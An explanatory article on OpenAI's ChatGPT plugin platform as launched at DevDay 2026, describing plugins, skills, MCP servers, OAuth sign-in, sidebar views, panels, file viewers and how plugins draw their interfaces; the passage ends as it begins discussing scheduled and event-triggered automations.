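# ChatGPT plugin extensions and Plugin Creator: how OpenAI's app platform works

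## What are ChatGPT plugin extensions, and what did OpenAI launch in September 2026?

ChatGPT plugin extensions are screens that an outside service can display inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant. An extension can be a view that opens from the sidebar, an interactive panel, or a viewer or editor for a type of file. OpenAI introduced extensions on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference, along with a tool for building plugins and several changes to how people find and use them.

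Plugins are older than extensions. A plugin lets a person use a service such as Slack, where colleagues exchange messages, or Google Drive, where they keep files, without leaving ChatGPT. For example, she can ask what her team decided about a deadline, and ChatGPT searches Slack and answers in text. With an extension, a service can also have a sidebar icon that opens it in full screen, or a panel beside the conversation where she selects an item and asks ChatGPT to work on it. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes both arrangements, but neither that page nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* shows that Slack or Google Drive had an extension at launch.

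ChatGPT already had interactive screens before September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) presented services with controls that people could use in the chat. Those controls appeared during a conversation, whereas an extension's sidebar view stays in place and can be opened before a person asks ChatGPT anything. In *Vibe Check*, published on the day of the launch, Dan Shipper (2026) called extensions full apps inside ChatGPT.

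### What a plugin contains

OpenAI's developer page *Plugin architecture* defines plugins as the packages that people find, install, share and publish in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A plugin can contain skills, an MCP server, or both.

A skill is a set of written instructions for a task someone does repeatedly, along with any templates or examples. According to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, plugins add things that ChatGPT can do, and skills save how a person wants them done. A plugin can consist of only a skill. For example, a house style for weekly reports doesn't need a connection to an outside service.

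The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and functions. The plugin's developer runs an MCP server, which is the program at the service's end of that connection. Each function the server offers is called a tool. One tool might search messages, and another might send one. According to OpenAI's *MCP server*, the model calls a tool with structured inputs, which means it fills in named fields, such as a search phrase and a date, instead of writing a free-form request. OpenAI advises developers to put data, sign-in and actions in the server and reusable instructions in the skill.

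The help page gives the example of a plugin for project updates, which gathers progress from Slack and Linear, a project-tracking service, and drafts a weekly summary of milestones and blockers. The connections to Slack and Linear supply the facts, and a skill contains the template that keeps each summary in the same format. This plugin doesn't need its own screen, but if its maker added a panel where people could click through the week's blockers, that panel would be an extension.

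### Plugin, extension and app

"App" is the most confusing of the three words because OpenAI has changed its meaning. From October 2025, an app was a third-party service that people used inside ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI merged apps with the plugins it offered in Codex and called both "plugins". Alpic, a vendor of MCP software, told developers at the time that their existing apps had already moved across and didn't need to be resubmitted, because a plugin wraps the existing app.

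A plugin is the package a user installs. Apps, which each connect ChatGPT to a particular service, are now components of plugins, and a plugin may include several apps or none. The extension is the part of the plugin that the user can see and click on.

Installing a plugin that contains the Slack app does not sign the user in to Slack, because the app has its own authorisation step. An administrator can switch off an app without removing the plugin, and skills that do not depend on the app may keep working. An extension can also be missing while the rest of the plugin works, because some interactive views exist only on desktop, web or mobile.

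OpenAI does not use its own terms consistently, however. The help page that defines an app as a connection also calls the full-screen views in the sidebar "interactive apps". The keynote used the word loosely too. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the event, reports that ChatGPT's ecosystem has more than 4,000 apps, which OpenAI's new always-on agents, called dots, can use. That figure covers apps in general, not just those with sidebar views, and extensions had launched only hours earlier.

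Two other features resemble extensions but are separate from them. Site tools let ChatGPT use actions that an open web page provides, without a plugin. Intelligent UI, which OpenAI began rolling out on 7 October 2026, lets ChatGPT produce calculators, diagrams or small games in its replies. With Intelligent UI, the model decides what to show, whereas a plugin's developer designs an extension in advance.

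### The DevDay announcement

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number of major announcements at more than 20, with the plugin news under a heading about customising ChatGPT. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, set out the plugin changes in most detail:

- A plugin can have its own entry in ChatGPT's sidebar.
- Developers can build interactive panels in which people work while they talk to ChatGPT.
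- Developers can build viewers for the file types that their products support. OpenAI's release notes add editors, so a person may be able to change such a file as well as look at it.
- A tool called Plugin Creator helps people build plugins.
- A redesigned submission process gives developers clearer feedback.
- OpenAI is improving how it ranks and recommends plugins, both in the Plugin Directory, where people browse for them, and in conversations.
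- Plugins can start an automation when something changes in a connected service. A new task on a project board, for example, could prompt ChatGPT to read the linked documents and draft a plan while the user is away.
- People can connect supported plugins to ChatGPT Sites, the websites and small web applications that they make and host in ChatGPT. Each colleague signs in to the same Site with her own permissions and sees her own connected data.

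Only the sidebar entries, panels and file viewers on this list are extensions. The other items concern plugins in general, including those with no visual interface.

Some of it was also unfinished. According to 杨, OpenAI was still improving the ranking and adding support for MCP Events, the proposed addition to MCP that the automations depend on. The release notes of the same day list event-triggered automations as already available in supported plugins. Both accounts can be right, because the feature works only in plugins whose developers have added it. OpenAI says on its help page that more plugins will support events as their developers add the feature.

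Сизов (2026), in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that ChatGPT will begin to suggest apps when it recognises that one could help with a task. OpenAI had already described such in-conversation suggestions when it launched apps in October 2025, so the 2026 change is better read as an attempt to make them work well.

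With the announcement, OpenAI assured people that they would always choose which plugins to use and approve each one's access separately. This describes personal accounts more accurately than work accounts. In a workspace, which is an organisation's shared ChatGPT account, an administrator can have a plugin installed automatically for every eligible member, and some apps use a connection that the administrator has set up in advance. An automatically installed plugin still can't access data beyond what its connection allows.

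OpenAI told developers they could launch these new experiences to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". Сизов attributes the 1.2 billion users to ChatGPT itself. Either way, the figure measures the audience a developer could in principle reach, not how many people open a plugin in a given week.

### Who can use what

OpenAI did not specify which subscription plans include several parts of the launch. The table combines OpenAI's release notes and help page with 杨's account of plugins inside Sites.

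| Part of the platform | Plans named | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin Directory | All ChatGPT plans | People see the plugins available to their plan and workspace |
| Sidebar views, panels, file viewers and editors | None | Account connections and workspace permissions apply; features vary by plugin and device |
| Plugin Creator | None for the tool itself | People install it from the Plugin Directory |
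| Building a plugin whose app runs on a ChatGPT Site | All ChatGPT plans | In a workspace, an administrator must allow it |
| Event-triggered automations | None | The plugin must support events, and the connected account must have access to them |
| Connecting plugins to a Site | Business, Enterprise, Healthcare and Education | Each colleague uses her own permissions and data |

One of the two rows about Sites covers using a Site to host a plugin's app, which people on any plan can set up. The other covers a Site that gets its data from existing plugins, for which 杨 lists only the plans for organisations.

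OpenAI's 29 September note on extensions does not specify plans, regions or a rollout schedule. Other notes published that day are more specific. The note on Space, a shared area for documents and files, lists the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and the note on dots lists the countries where the launch will come later. Extensions are probably available wherever their plugin is, with no plan restriction of their own, but OpenAI does not say so outright.

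Some plugins work only on certain platforms. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI added plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on all plans, but only on the web, in the desktop app and on iOS. Other plugins are labelled "Desktop only" and cannot run in ChatGPT on the web, even if an extension is added to them.

On Enterprise plans, members can use plugins by default, but an administrator must grant them permission before they can upload plugins or create ones that use MCP servers.

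### Which services had an extension at launch

OpenAI's release note on extensions names no services, and its help page, which OpenAI was still updating in late November 2026, does not link any service to an extension. The help page gives Slack and Google Drive as examples of connected apps. *Plugins and skills* says that ChatGPT uses the Slack plugin to find conversations, summarise them and draft messages, and it describes the plugins for Gmail, Google Calendar and Notion, a service for shared notes, in similar terms. This evidence suggests that all five services had ordinary plugins, but there is no confirmation that any had a sidebar view, a panel or a file viewer on 29 September.

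The closest candidates for examples of extensions are in two of OpenAI's own plugins, Code Review and Meetings, which were also released that day. Code Review lets people read proposed changes to a program, go through the problems found and discuss them with Codex. That sounds like a panel beside a conversation, but OpenAI doesn't call it an extension in the release notes. Meetings takes notes on what people say and saves summaries in Space, which may not have needed an extension.

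Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI does not explain whether an app that already showed a map in its replies now has an extension. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* mentions that some apps provide interactive experiences such as maps or cards, and the help page on plugins lists interactive views within a conversation among the things that extensions add. If those earlier maps and cards count, a number of services had something like an extension before the word came into use. A narrower definition would require a sidebar view, a standing panel or a file viewer, and OpenAI's release notes and help page do not identify any outside service that had one.

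OpenAI also doesn't list the "supported file types" for file viewers, so a company whose product uses an unusual format cannot tell from the announcement whether a viewer for it would work. The release notes don't specify which kinds of extension appear on which devices. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, where developers might look for technical details, had no entry for the launch as of late November. Its newest items were from August, a month before the launch.

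## How does a plugin let ChatGPT use another service?

Plugins with MCP servers let ChatGPT do things it can't do on its own, such as read a company's Slack channels or save a file in someone's Google Drive. The user first has to sign in to each service and approve the access.

### The files in a plugin

A plugin is a folder of files. In the current format, the only required file is the manifest, `plugin.json`, which gives the plugin's name and usually its version, description and author. OpenAI's *Package your plugin* places the manifest at the top of the folder. Its August 2026 version required the manifest in a subfolder, as `.codex-plugin/plugin.json`, and ChatGPT still accepts plugins built that way.

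The new position comes from Agent Plugins, an open format that OpenAI announced in August. Dash (2026) reports in *What are Agent Plugins?* that OpenAI developed it with GitHub, Cursor, AWS and Vercel, and that other coding products such as VS Code and Cursor also accept it. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Agent Plugins 1.0* that the manifest allows ten top-level fields and requires only two. The required fields are presumably the name and a reference to the format's rules, since one of OpenAI's examples contains only these and settings for OpenAI's own products.

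| File or folder | What it contains | When a plugin needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `plugin.json` | The plugin's name and other basic details | Always, in the current format |
| `skills/` | A folder for each skill, with its instructions in a file called `SKILL.md` | When it has skills |
| `mcp.json` | The address of an MCP server and the sign-in method | When the package itself sets up the server connection |
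| `.app.json` | The ID of an MCP server already registered in ChatGPT | When it uses a registered connection |
| `.codex-plugin/plugin.json` | OpenAI-specific settings in the older layout | Never in a new plugin; it remains as a fallback |
| `assets/` | Icons, logos and screenshots | Optional |

The folder normally contains a reference to the MCP server, not the server itself. The reference can be `mcp.json`, which gives the server's web address, or `.app.json`, which gives the ID of a connection the developer has already set up in ChatGPT. The name `.app.json` dates from when OpenAI called these connections apps.

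The manifest points to `.app.json` from a block of OpenAI-specific settings confusingly named `extensions`. The settings OpenAI documents for this block include the plugin's icon, sample prompts and registered servers, but none of them creates a sidebar view or a panel. If the block is present, ChatGPT ignores all the OpenAI-specific settings in the older manifest, so a developer who moved only the icon to the new block would lose a server connection listed in the old file. Plugin Creator still produces the older layout, so both layouts will probably remain in use for some time.

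For example, OpenAI's *Google Drive* lists one app and five skills in the Drive plugin. The skills cover Drive itself, comments, Docs, Sheets and Slides.

A package can declare several MCP servers, but according to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, a developer can connect only one per plugin. The rule seems to have exceptions. Healthcare Public Data, a plugin OpenAI added on 1 September 2026 for clinicians in the United States, includes nine apps.

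### Skills alone, or skills with a server

OpenAI's smallest example of a complete plugin has two short files, a manifest and a skill named "hello". The skill's only instruction is to greet the user warmly and ask how to help.

OpenAI also suggests a more useful plugin that doesn't need a server. It helps users follow up on meetings, with separate skills for writing a recap, finding the action items and preparing an email to the customer. The user supplies the notes without signing in to anything, and the developer doesn't have to receive her data.

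But that plugin couldn't fetch the notes from the service where her team keeps them. To do that, it would need an MCP server, or the user would need another plugin that has one.

Skills remain useful in plugins that have a server, because a list of available actions doesn't show what order to use them in. skills.sh, a site that republishes skills, has a copy of the main skill in OpenAI's Slack plugin. It tells the model to read the relevant Slack messages first and then move to a more specific skill, such as one for channel recaps, daily digests or draft replies. It also tells the model to reread the formatting rules for outgoing messages before sending anything. Similarly, the main Drive skill, copied in skills.sh's *Google Drive*, tells the model to find the right file and then turn to the skill for documents, spreadsheets or slides.

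A skill can't enforce a rule, though, because the model usually follows the skill's instructions but may not. The server can refuse a request, so OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* advises developers to check a user's access there on every request and never leave that decision to the model. For example, a company that wanted to stop junior staff from deleting projects would have to write that rule into the server's code rather than rely on an instruction in a skill.

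Once a plugin is public, OpenAI picks up changes to its server automatically, and eligible changes go live after passing automated checks. The actions a plugin offers can therefore change without the user installing a new version. To change a skill, however, the developer must upload the package again.

### How the model chooses a tool

OpenAI's *Quickstart* includes a very simple tool, `roll_dice`, on a public server that needs no sign-in. When someone asks for one roll of a 20-sided die, the model calls `roll_dice` with the field `sides` set to 20, and the server returns a number from 1 to 20.

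The model knows what to send because the developer has written a definition of the tool. *Build an MCP server* includes a fuller one for `list_projects`, a tool for a made-up service called Acme:

| Part of the definition | What it contains in `list_projects` |
|---|---|
| Name and title | `list_projects`, with the title "List projects" for people |
| Description | When to use it: someone wants to find or review projects in Acme |
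| Input fields | An optional `status`, either "active" or "archived" |
| Structured result | A list of projects, each with an ID, name and status |
| Risk labels | The tool only reads data |

Suppose a manager asks which of her projects are still running. The model calls the tool with `status` set to "active", and the server returns the matching projects. If she then asks to rename one, the model can pass that project's ID to a second tool, `update_project`, so the right project is updated even if another has a similar name. Besides this structured data, a result can contain ordinary text for the model and a part called `_meta`, which is hidden from the model. OpenAI warns developers not to put secrets in any of these three parts.

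The model chooses a tool from these definitions, without seeing the code behind them. A poor description can therefore leave a working tool unused or cause it to run at the wrong moment. If a tool for creating calendar events is described as "manages time-related items", the model might well call it when someone asks for a reminder. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* recommends starting each description with "Use this when…" and adding the cases to avoid, such as "Do not use for reminders". *Define tools* adds that developers should describe what the user wants, not how the service works internally, and check for overlapping descriptions between tools.

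Developers can test the wording with prompts that name the product, prompts that describe only the goal, and prompts the tool should not handle. OpenAI suggests changing one part of the definition at a time, so that the developer knows which change helped. It also prioritizes avoiding unwanted calls over catching every request the tool could serve.

Good wording doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the tool. In *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer wrote that his travel app ran correctly whenever he named it but rarely when he typed something like "I want to book a trip", even though his description explicitly covered that request and the app passed in a separate testing program. This is one person's report and seems to date from before apps became plugins, but it suggests that ChatGPT's choice depends on more than the text a developer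 controls.

Because wording matters, developers also have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's *App guidelines* prohibit descriptions that steer the model away from other plugins, for example by telling it to prefer one over the rest. An earlier version of the rules, in OpenAI's *Plugins*, also prohibits promotional tool names such as `pick_me` and `best`.

A server can also supply instructions that apply to several of its tools. Acme's instructions might have the model look up a project and confirm its status before changing it. OpenAI recommends putting the most important points in the first 512 characters.

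### Connecting an account

A dice roller doesn't need to know who is asking, but a tool that reads private messages does. OpenAI's *Authentication* requires servers with private data to use OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets someone give one service limited access to her account on another. It works as follows:

1. ChatGPT asks the MCP server for a short document that names the service's sign-in server and can also list the permissions available.
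2. ChatGPT reads a second document, published by the sign-in server, to find out where to send the user.
3. ChatGPT identifies itself to the sign-in server, either with a public file that OpenAI hosts or by registering for that connection.
4. The user goes to the service's own sign-in page, where she signs in and approves the permissions that ChatGPT requests. This happens when she first uses a tool that needs her account, or earlier if she selects "Connect" in the plugin's settings.
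5. The sign-in server issues a temporary code, which ChatGPT exchanges for an access token. The token is a piece of data that represents her approval.
6. ChatGPT attaches the token to its later requests. Each time, the MCP server must check that the token is genuine, hasn't expired, was meant for this server and covers the action.

The user enters her password on the service's page, so ChatGPT gets a token instead of the password. ChatGPT also creates a secret before the user signs in and must present it when exchanging the code in the fifth step, so someone who intercepted only the code couldn't use it.

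Each permission on the approval page is called a scope. Slack has one scope for creating reminders, `reminders:write`, and another for uploading files, `files:write`. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, ChatGPT requests only the Google scopes that the enabled actions need. If OpenAI or an administrator later adds a Slack action that needs another scope, ChatGPT may prompt the user to reconnect, but existing Slack actions should keep working in the meantime.

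A scope allows ChatGPT to take a type of action, while the service's own permissions determine which items it can act on. If a user lets ChatGPT read her Drive files, it still can't open a salary spreadsheet that a colleague hasn't shared with her. Even if she can edit a document herself, ChatGPT can't edit it for her unless she has granted the scope for changing files.

In organisations, two administrators may also have to approve access. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* explains that a ChatGPT administrator decides which Drive actions are available, while a Google Workspace administrator separately approves the scopes those actions need. If only the ChatGPT administrator allows editing, ChatGPT may be able to show an employee a file but get an error when it tries to update it.

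### Using several accounts

People with separate work and personal accounts used to have to choose which one to connect. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI let users on paid plans connect several accounts to its plugins for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts. On 17 September, it extended the feature to other plugins and to all ChatGPT plans. Someone can now ask when she is free on Thursday, and ChatGPT can check both her work and family calendars.

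The model selects an account based on the wording of the request. Each tool call then runs with that account's token and permissions, so a call made through a personal account can't reach files that only the work account can access. But the model could still select the wrong account. For example, "Email Sam that I'll be late" is ambiguous if both address books contain a Sam. The simplest precaution is to name the account in the request.

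Developers can help ChatGPT tell accounts apart by adding a tool that returns a permanent ID for the connected account and a label such as "Alex, work". OpenAI advises against using an email address as the ID, because addresses can change or pass to someone else. People can connect several accounts without this tool, but the labels may be less reliable.

OpenAI's September note doesn't list the plugins that support the feature. Slack supports it, since its help page explains how to connect a second workspace. The Drive page is less clear. It tells people with more than one Google account to connect the one that can open the files they need.

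### An example from request to result

Suppose a user types, "Summarise this week's messages in our Slack channel and save the summary to Google Drive." She has connected both accounts and has a paid ChatGPT plan, which the Slack app requires. The steps below are illustrative because OpenAI doesn't publish a record of this exact task, so the order of the calls and the details of the Slack requests are assumptions.

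| Step | What ChatGPT sends | What it gets back | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the channel | To Slack: the channel's name | The channel's ID | Probably none |
| Read the messages | To Slack: the ID and this week's dates | The messages she is allowed to see | Probably none |
| Write the summary | Nothing to Slack or Google | | None |
| Create a document | To Google: a title and file type | The new file's ID and link | ChatGPT may ask |
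| Add the text | To Google: the file's ID and the summary | Confirmation | ChatGPT may ask |

Each plugin supports its half of the task. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* gives almost the same request as a sample prompt, asking for a summary of one channel's discussions from the current week. The Drive page lists creating and updating files among the actions ChatGPT can take. The last two steps in the table also match OpenAI's skill for Google Docs, copied in Tessl's *Google Docs*. In that skill, the model calls a tool named `_create_file` and then adds the content with a separate update. `_create_file` is the tool's name in Codex, and its name in ChatGPT may differ.

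"Our Slack channel" could mean any of several channels, so ChatGPT would have to work out which one she means from the conversation or ask her. The channel name it uses doesn't have to be exact. In an example on Slack's help page, "marketing-team" finds "marketing-teams".

Each company may see only part of the data. Slack receives the channel and the dates, and OpenAI receives the messages because the model has to read them. Google receives the summary but not the messages behind it. OpenAI's rules for developers bar a plugin's server from asking for the full conversation or trying to reconstruct it, so Slack shouldn't learn that the summary is going to Google.

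Slack's permissions limit which messages ChatGPT can fetch, but they don't apply to the summary it writes. If the user asks ChatGPT to summarize a private channel and save the document in a shared Drive folder, everyone with access to that folder can read the summary, including people who aren't in the channel.

She approved the general permissions when she connected the two accounts. ChatGPT can still ask her to confirm a particular action, and it is more likely to ask before saving the file than before reading messages. The default setting is "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may" ask for confirmation before it changes something in Drive, so she might not see a prompt before the document appears.

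The task can also fail halfway. If her company's Google administrator has blocked the scope for creating files, ChatGPT can still read Slack and write the summary, but it will get an error when it tries to save the file. She could copy the text from the chat and save it herself. If ChatGPT stops without a clear result, OpenAI advises checking the destination file before trying again. The first attempt may have worked, and a second could leave her with two copies.

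## What can an extension show and do inside ChatGPT?

Extensions are for tasks where people need to see something, point to part of it or change it by hand. A Slack summary doesn't need a screen of its own, because a user can ask for it in one sentence and read the result as text. It is much harder to describe in words which box in a diagram should move or which corner of a photo is too dark.

### Sidebar views

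Once users have opened a sidebar view from its icon, OpenAI suggests that they browse and then ask ChatGPT for help with what they are working on.

The online whiteboard tldraw, an outside service, announced a sidebar view on launch day. Gilboy (2026) describes the view in *Introducing tldraw for ChatGPT and Codex*. A signed-in user sees all her boards and can switch between workspaces. She can open a board or start a new one, ask ChatGPT to draw on it, and then edit the drawing by hand. Each board is an ordinary file in her tldraw account, so her older boards also appear, and colleagues can work on a board with her at the same time.

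She can direct ChatGPT to a particular board by typing `@tldraw` in a message and searching for the board. Extensions let people mention individual items this way, whereas an @ mention of an ordinary plugin selects the whole plugin. She can also tag an agent in a comment on the board, and the comment's position shows which part of the drawing she means.

OpenAI's own features already had places like this, such as the Health tab, which shows a dashboard of the user's medical records and activity data. OpenAI began rolling out Health in the United States in July 2026, and says that from 28 September people could select a chart or record in the tab and get an explanation of it. On 29 September, extensions gave outside developers a way to build something similar.

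### Panels beside the conversation

Adobe's plugin shows what a panel adds to a conversation. When it launched on 6 August (Adobe, 2026), users described the image, video or PDF they wanted, and the plugin combined the right tools from more than 70. Its interactive controls appeared within the conversation. Stout's *Adobe ChatGPT plugin gets interactive editing* reports that Adobe has since added editors in side panels, where users can brush over part of an image to select it, adjust hue or contrast with sliders, and edit the text of a PDF.

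She can paint over a shadow with the brush instead of typing "the shadow to the left of the second chair", and move a slider until the picture looks right instead of asking for "slightly warmer" three times. Adobe's editors fit OpenAI's description of a panel, so they are probably extensions.

OpenAI's release note and help page don't specify whether the user opens a panel or ChatGPT opens it when a task needs one. This may depend on the plugin.

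### File viewers and editors

A company that makes design software could use a file viewer to let people look at its drawings in ChatGPT without converting them to PDF first.

ChatGPT could already do this for a few widely used services. On 13 August 2026, OpenAI added Google Drive to Library, the part of ChatGPT that holds a user's saved files. Users with the Drive plugin could keep a Google document, spreadsheet or presentation open beside the conversation while they asked ChatGPT to summarise it or compare it with another file. They could find the file in Library or mention it with @, and could also select a whole folder. ChatGPT could update the original if Drive and the user's permissions allowed it.

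The first version worked only on the web, left out Shared Drives (which belong to a team instead of one person), and lacked some of Google's editing and collaboration features. Box, Dropbox and SharePoint joined Library on 10 September, with file previews beside the conversation and citations that lead back to the source.

A Google document open beside the chat and a drawing in a plugin's viewer may look much the same to the user. The main difference is that OpenAI built Drive and the other three services into Library, whereas extensions let a plugin's developer add a viewer for her own format. OpenAI's launch note and help page don't explain which plugin opens a file if two support the same type, or whether a user can highlight one paragraph and ask about only that.

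An editor might also be faster than having ChatGPT work through a website. Shipper found that edits appeared very slowly when his dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents, wrote in Google Docs through a browser, but ChatGPT's own documents didn't have that lag. A plugin's editor may be slower than those documents because it also depends on the developer's server.

### Forms

When a task needs details from the user before it can start, a plugin can collect them with a form. A travel plugin might ask for the dates, number of travellers and budget all at once, so ChatGPT doesn't have to ask for them one by one. A form lets the user enter new information instead of selecting an existing item. Forms suit tools well because tools also take their inputs as named fields. A form can also prevent some mistakes, for instance by offering a calendar instead of a blank box for the date.

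Plugins can also have their own settings. OpenAI doesn't explain how settings differ from forms, but presumably a form covers one task, while a setting applies until the user changes it.

Under OpenAI's developer rules as of August 2026, a plugin can't collect passwords, payment-card details, government identity numbers or protected health information. A travel form, for example, could ask for a departure date but not a passport number.

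If a form or view doesn't appear, the app it needs may not be connected, or an administrator may have restricted the user's access.

### What plugins could already display

Before extensions, plugins could display an interface in four ways. OpenAI advised developers to start inside the conversation and to take more space only when the task needed it.

| Display | What it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
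| Inline card | One result, a confirmation or a few actions | A booking to confirm |
| Inline carousel | A choice among a few similar items with pictures | Restaurants for tonight |
| Fullscreen | A task that needs more room | A map or an editing canvas |
| Picture-in-picture | An activity that continues while the user chats | A game or a video |

Full-screen interfaces aren't new. The message box also stayed available in full screen, so a user could already look at a map and ask ChatGPT about it. But she first needed ChatGPT to call the right tool in a conversation, and she would normally go back to that conversation to find the map again. With a sidebar icon, she can skip both steps.

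### How a plugin draws its interface

A plugin's interface is a small web page that the developer writes and ChatGPT displays. OpenAI's August documentation, which predates extensions, sets out the method:

1. The developer registers the page on the MCP server. It has an address such as `ui://project-board/v1.html` and the content type `text/html;profile=mcp-app`.
2. She puts that address in a tool's definition, in the field `_meta.ui.resourceUri`.
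3. When the model calls the tool, ChatGPT loads the page in an iframe, a frame that holds one web page inside another.
4. ChatGPT sends the tool's result to the page in a message called `ui/notifications/tool-result`, and the page draws it.
5. When the user clicks something, the page can send messages back. `tools/call` runs another tool, `ui/message` sends a follow-up message to the conversation, and `ui/update-model-context` gives the model information such as which item she has selected.

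These messages are part of MCP Apps, an open standard for showing an MCP server's interface inside a chat product, so the same page can also work in other products that support the standard.

The iframe is isolated, so the page exchanges messages with ChatGPT and can't directly read the conversation around it. The developer has to list the outside web addresses the page uses. `connectDomains` covers requests for data, `resourceDomains` covers scripts, images and similar files, and `frameDomains` covers other websites embedded in the page. ChatGPT blocks embedded websites by default, and OpenAI gives plugins that use them extra review.

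ChatGPT can keep a stored copy of the page. After a major change, the developer should therefore publish the new version at a new address, such as one ending in `v2.html`, and update every tool that refers to the page.

ChatGPT also offers the page a set of functions under the name `window.openai`. Some duplicate the standard. For example, OpenAI describes `callTool` as a way for the page to run another tool, which `tools/call` now does. Others exist only in ChatGPT:

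- `uploadFile` and `selectFiles` let the page work with the user's files.
- `requestModal` opens a dialog box.
- `setWidgetState` saves a snapshot of the page's temporary state.
- `requestCheckout` opens a payment screen for a small group of approved sellers.

OpenAI recommends using the standard wherever it covers a task. For other tasks, the page should check that a function exists before calling it and have a fallback, since the page may be running in a different product. Confusingly, OpenAI called these functions "ChatGPT extensions" in August, before it used "extensions" for the new plugin feature.

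The September extensions probably use the August method, at least in part. OpenAI counts interactive views within a conversation as extensions, and MCP Apps could already produce those. The August method loads a page after the model calls a tool, but a sidebar view opens when the user selects an icon, so it needs an additional mechanism. A file viewer also needs a way to declare which file types it can open. Gilboy writes that tldraw's plugin is one of the first to use "OpenAI's new MCP spec", which suggests that OpenAI has added to the August method. Setting `_meta.ui.resourceUri` alone may therefore not be enough to put a plugin in the sidebar.

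### Separating data from display

If a developer attaches a page to every tool, ChatGPT may redraw the page each time the model looks something up. OpenAI therefore recommends using some tools to fetch data and others to draw the interface.

Its example is a plugin that shows homes as cards and on a map. The `search` tool can filter by city, price, bedrooms and bathrooms, but not by school zone. Suppose a user looks at the results and asks which homes are in the Richmond Primary School zone:

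1. The model calls `search`, which returns the ID and details of each home that matches the broad filters. Nothing appears on the screen yet.
2. The model works out which of those homes fit the question.
3. It calls a second tool, `render_listings_widget`, with only the matching IDs.
4. ChatGPT draws the cards and the map once, with the final list.

If `search` drew the map itself, the user would see every home that matched the broad filters, including those outside the school zone. The model could correct this only in its written answer, which would then disagree with the map. With separate tools, the model can reason about the results before anything appears, so the plugin can answer questions that its developer never built a filter for.

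OpenAI doesn't explain how the model would get the school zone's boundary. The details from `search` might include it, or the model might look it up with another tool. If the model guessed wrong, the map would show the wrong homes and look just as convincing.

The model also has to call the tools in the right order. OpenAI suggests stating the order in the drawing tool's description. For example, a developer could write in the description of `render_listings_widget` that the model should call `search` first.

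Some clicks don't need the model. In one version of OpenAI's dice example, a second tool, `render_dice_widget`, displays the number. A "Re-roll" button on the page calls `roll_dice` directly, and the number changes without ChatGPT reloading the page.

Separate data tools remain useful in products that can't display an interface. OpenAI asks developers to make sure their tools work without one, and notes that some tasks, such as checking a status in the background, often don't need one.

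### What the plugin remembers

OpenAI's August documentation divides an interface's "state", the information that can change as people use it, into three kinds. Users will expect some of this information to be as they left it when they return to a plugin.

| Kind of state | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Example in a plugin for homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business data | The MCP server or the outside service | Long term | A home's price, or the time of a viewing |
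| Interface state | The page on the screen | While that copy of the page is active | The home she has selected |
| Lasting preferences | Storage that the developer controls | Across conversations and devices | Her saved filters |

If she moves a viewing from Tuesday to Wednesday, the page calls a tool. The server checks the request, changes the booking and returns the updated version, which the page displays. If the page changed only its own copy, it would show Wednesday while the estate agent still expected her on Tuesday.

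Interface state is less important to store, but it can matter a great deal to the conversation. If she clicks on a home and types "Is this one near a station?", the page has to send her selection to the model with `ui/update-model-context`. If the developer forgets this, the panel could look right even though ChatGPT lacks the information to tell which home she means.

ChatGPT can preserve some interface state in a snapshot saved with `setWidgetState`. For pages with images, the developer can divide the snapshot into content for the model, private content it doesn't see, and the IDs of images it should receive later. A photo editor, for example, could share the pictures a user has selected without sending its menu layout. The snapshot belongs to one displayed copy of the page, so OpenAI warns against using it as permanent storage.

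Preferences belong on the developer's server, under the user's account. OpenAI advises against relying on browser storage, which web pages often use for this, because the extension's page runs in an isolated frame and preferences saved in a laptop's browser don't carry over to the user's phone.

These rules were written for interfaces inside a conversation, but they make even more sense for a sidebar view that people open repeatedly. tldraw's boards, for instance, are files in the user's tldraw account, so they don't depend on any one ChatGPT conversation.

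### Interfaces that ChatGPT makes itself

Intelligent UI lets ChatGPT put interactive elements, such as bill splitters, in its own answers. It began rolling out in the Chat tab on 7 October to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, with Free and Go users to follow from the next day. It doesn't work with the Pro reasoning option. Before the rollout, ChatGPT could make some interactive material, including quizzes in August and flashcards in September.

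A bill splitter that ChatGPT makes can work with the numbers in the conversation. An extension from a shared-expenses service could also show what each friend already owes and record a payment, because the plugin's server can access their accounts. The extension can look the same every time, whereas ChatGPT may split the next bill in plain text.

Whether something lasts doesn't reliably distinguish the two. ChatGPT makes flashcards and automatically saves them in Library, so a student can practise with them again without finding the original conversation.

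ChatGPT can also build an interface from a plugin's data. With OpenAI's Data plugin, released on 10 September, a user can ask about her company's figures and have ChatGPT create an interactive dashboard. A developer whose service mainly supplies figures might therefore not need to design her own charts. Under OpenAI's rules, plugins should offer something that ChatGPT can't already do, so an extension that is only a calculator is hard to justify.

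## How can plugins start work automatically or run inside a shared website?

ChatGPT can use a plugin when a person types a request or opens a panel. It can also start work at set times, or when a connected service signals that something has changed.

### Checking on a schedule or waiting for an event

A user expecting a parcel can have ChatGPT check her Gmail every hour for a delivery notice, an example from OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. OpenAI calls this a monitoring task. It can use what it found on earlier runs and stop once the parcel has arrived. In June 2026, CMOtech US, a news site for marketing executives, described monitoring tasks as running periodically, not in response to events.

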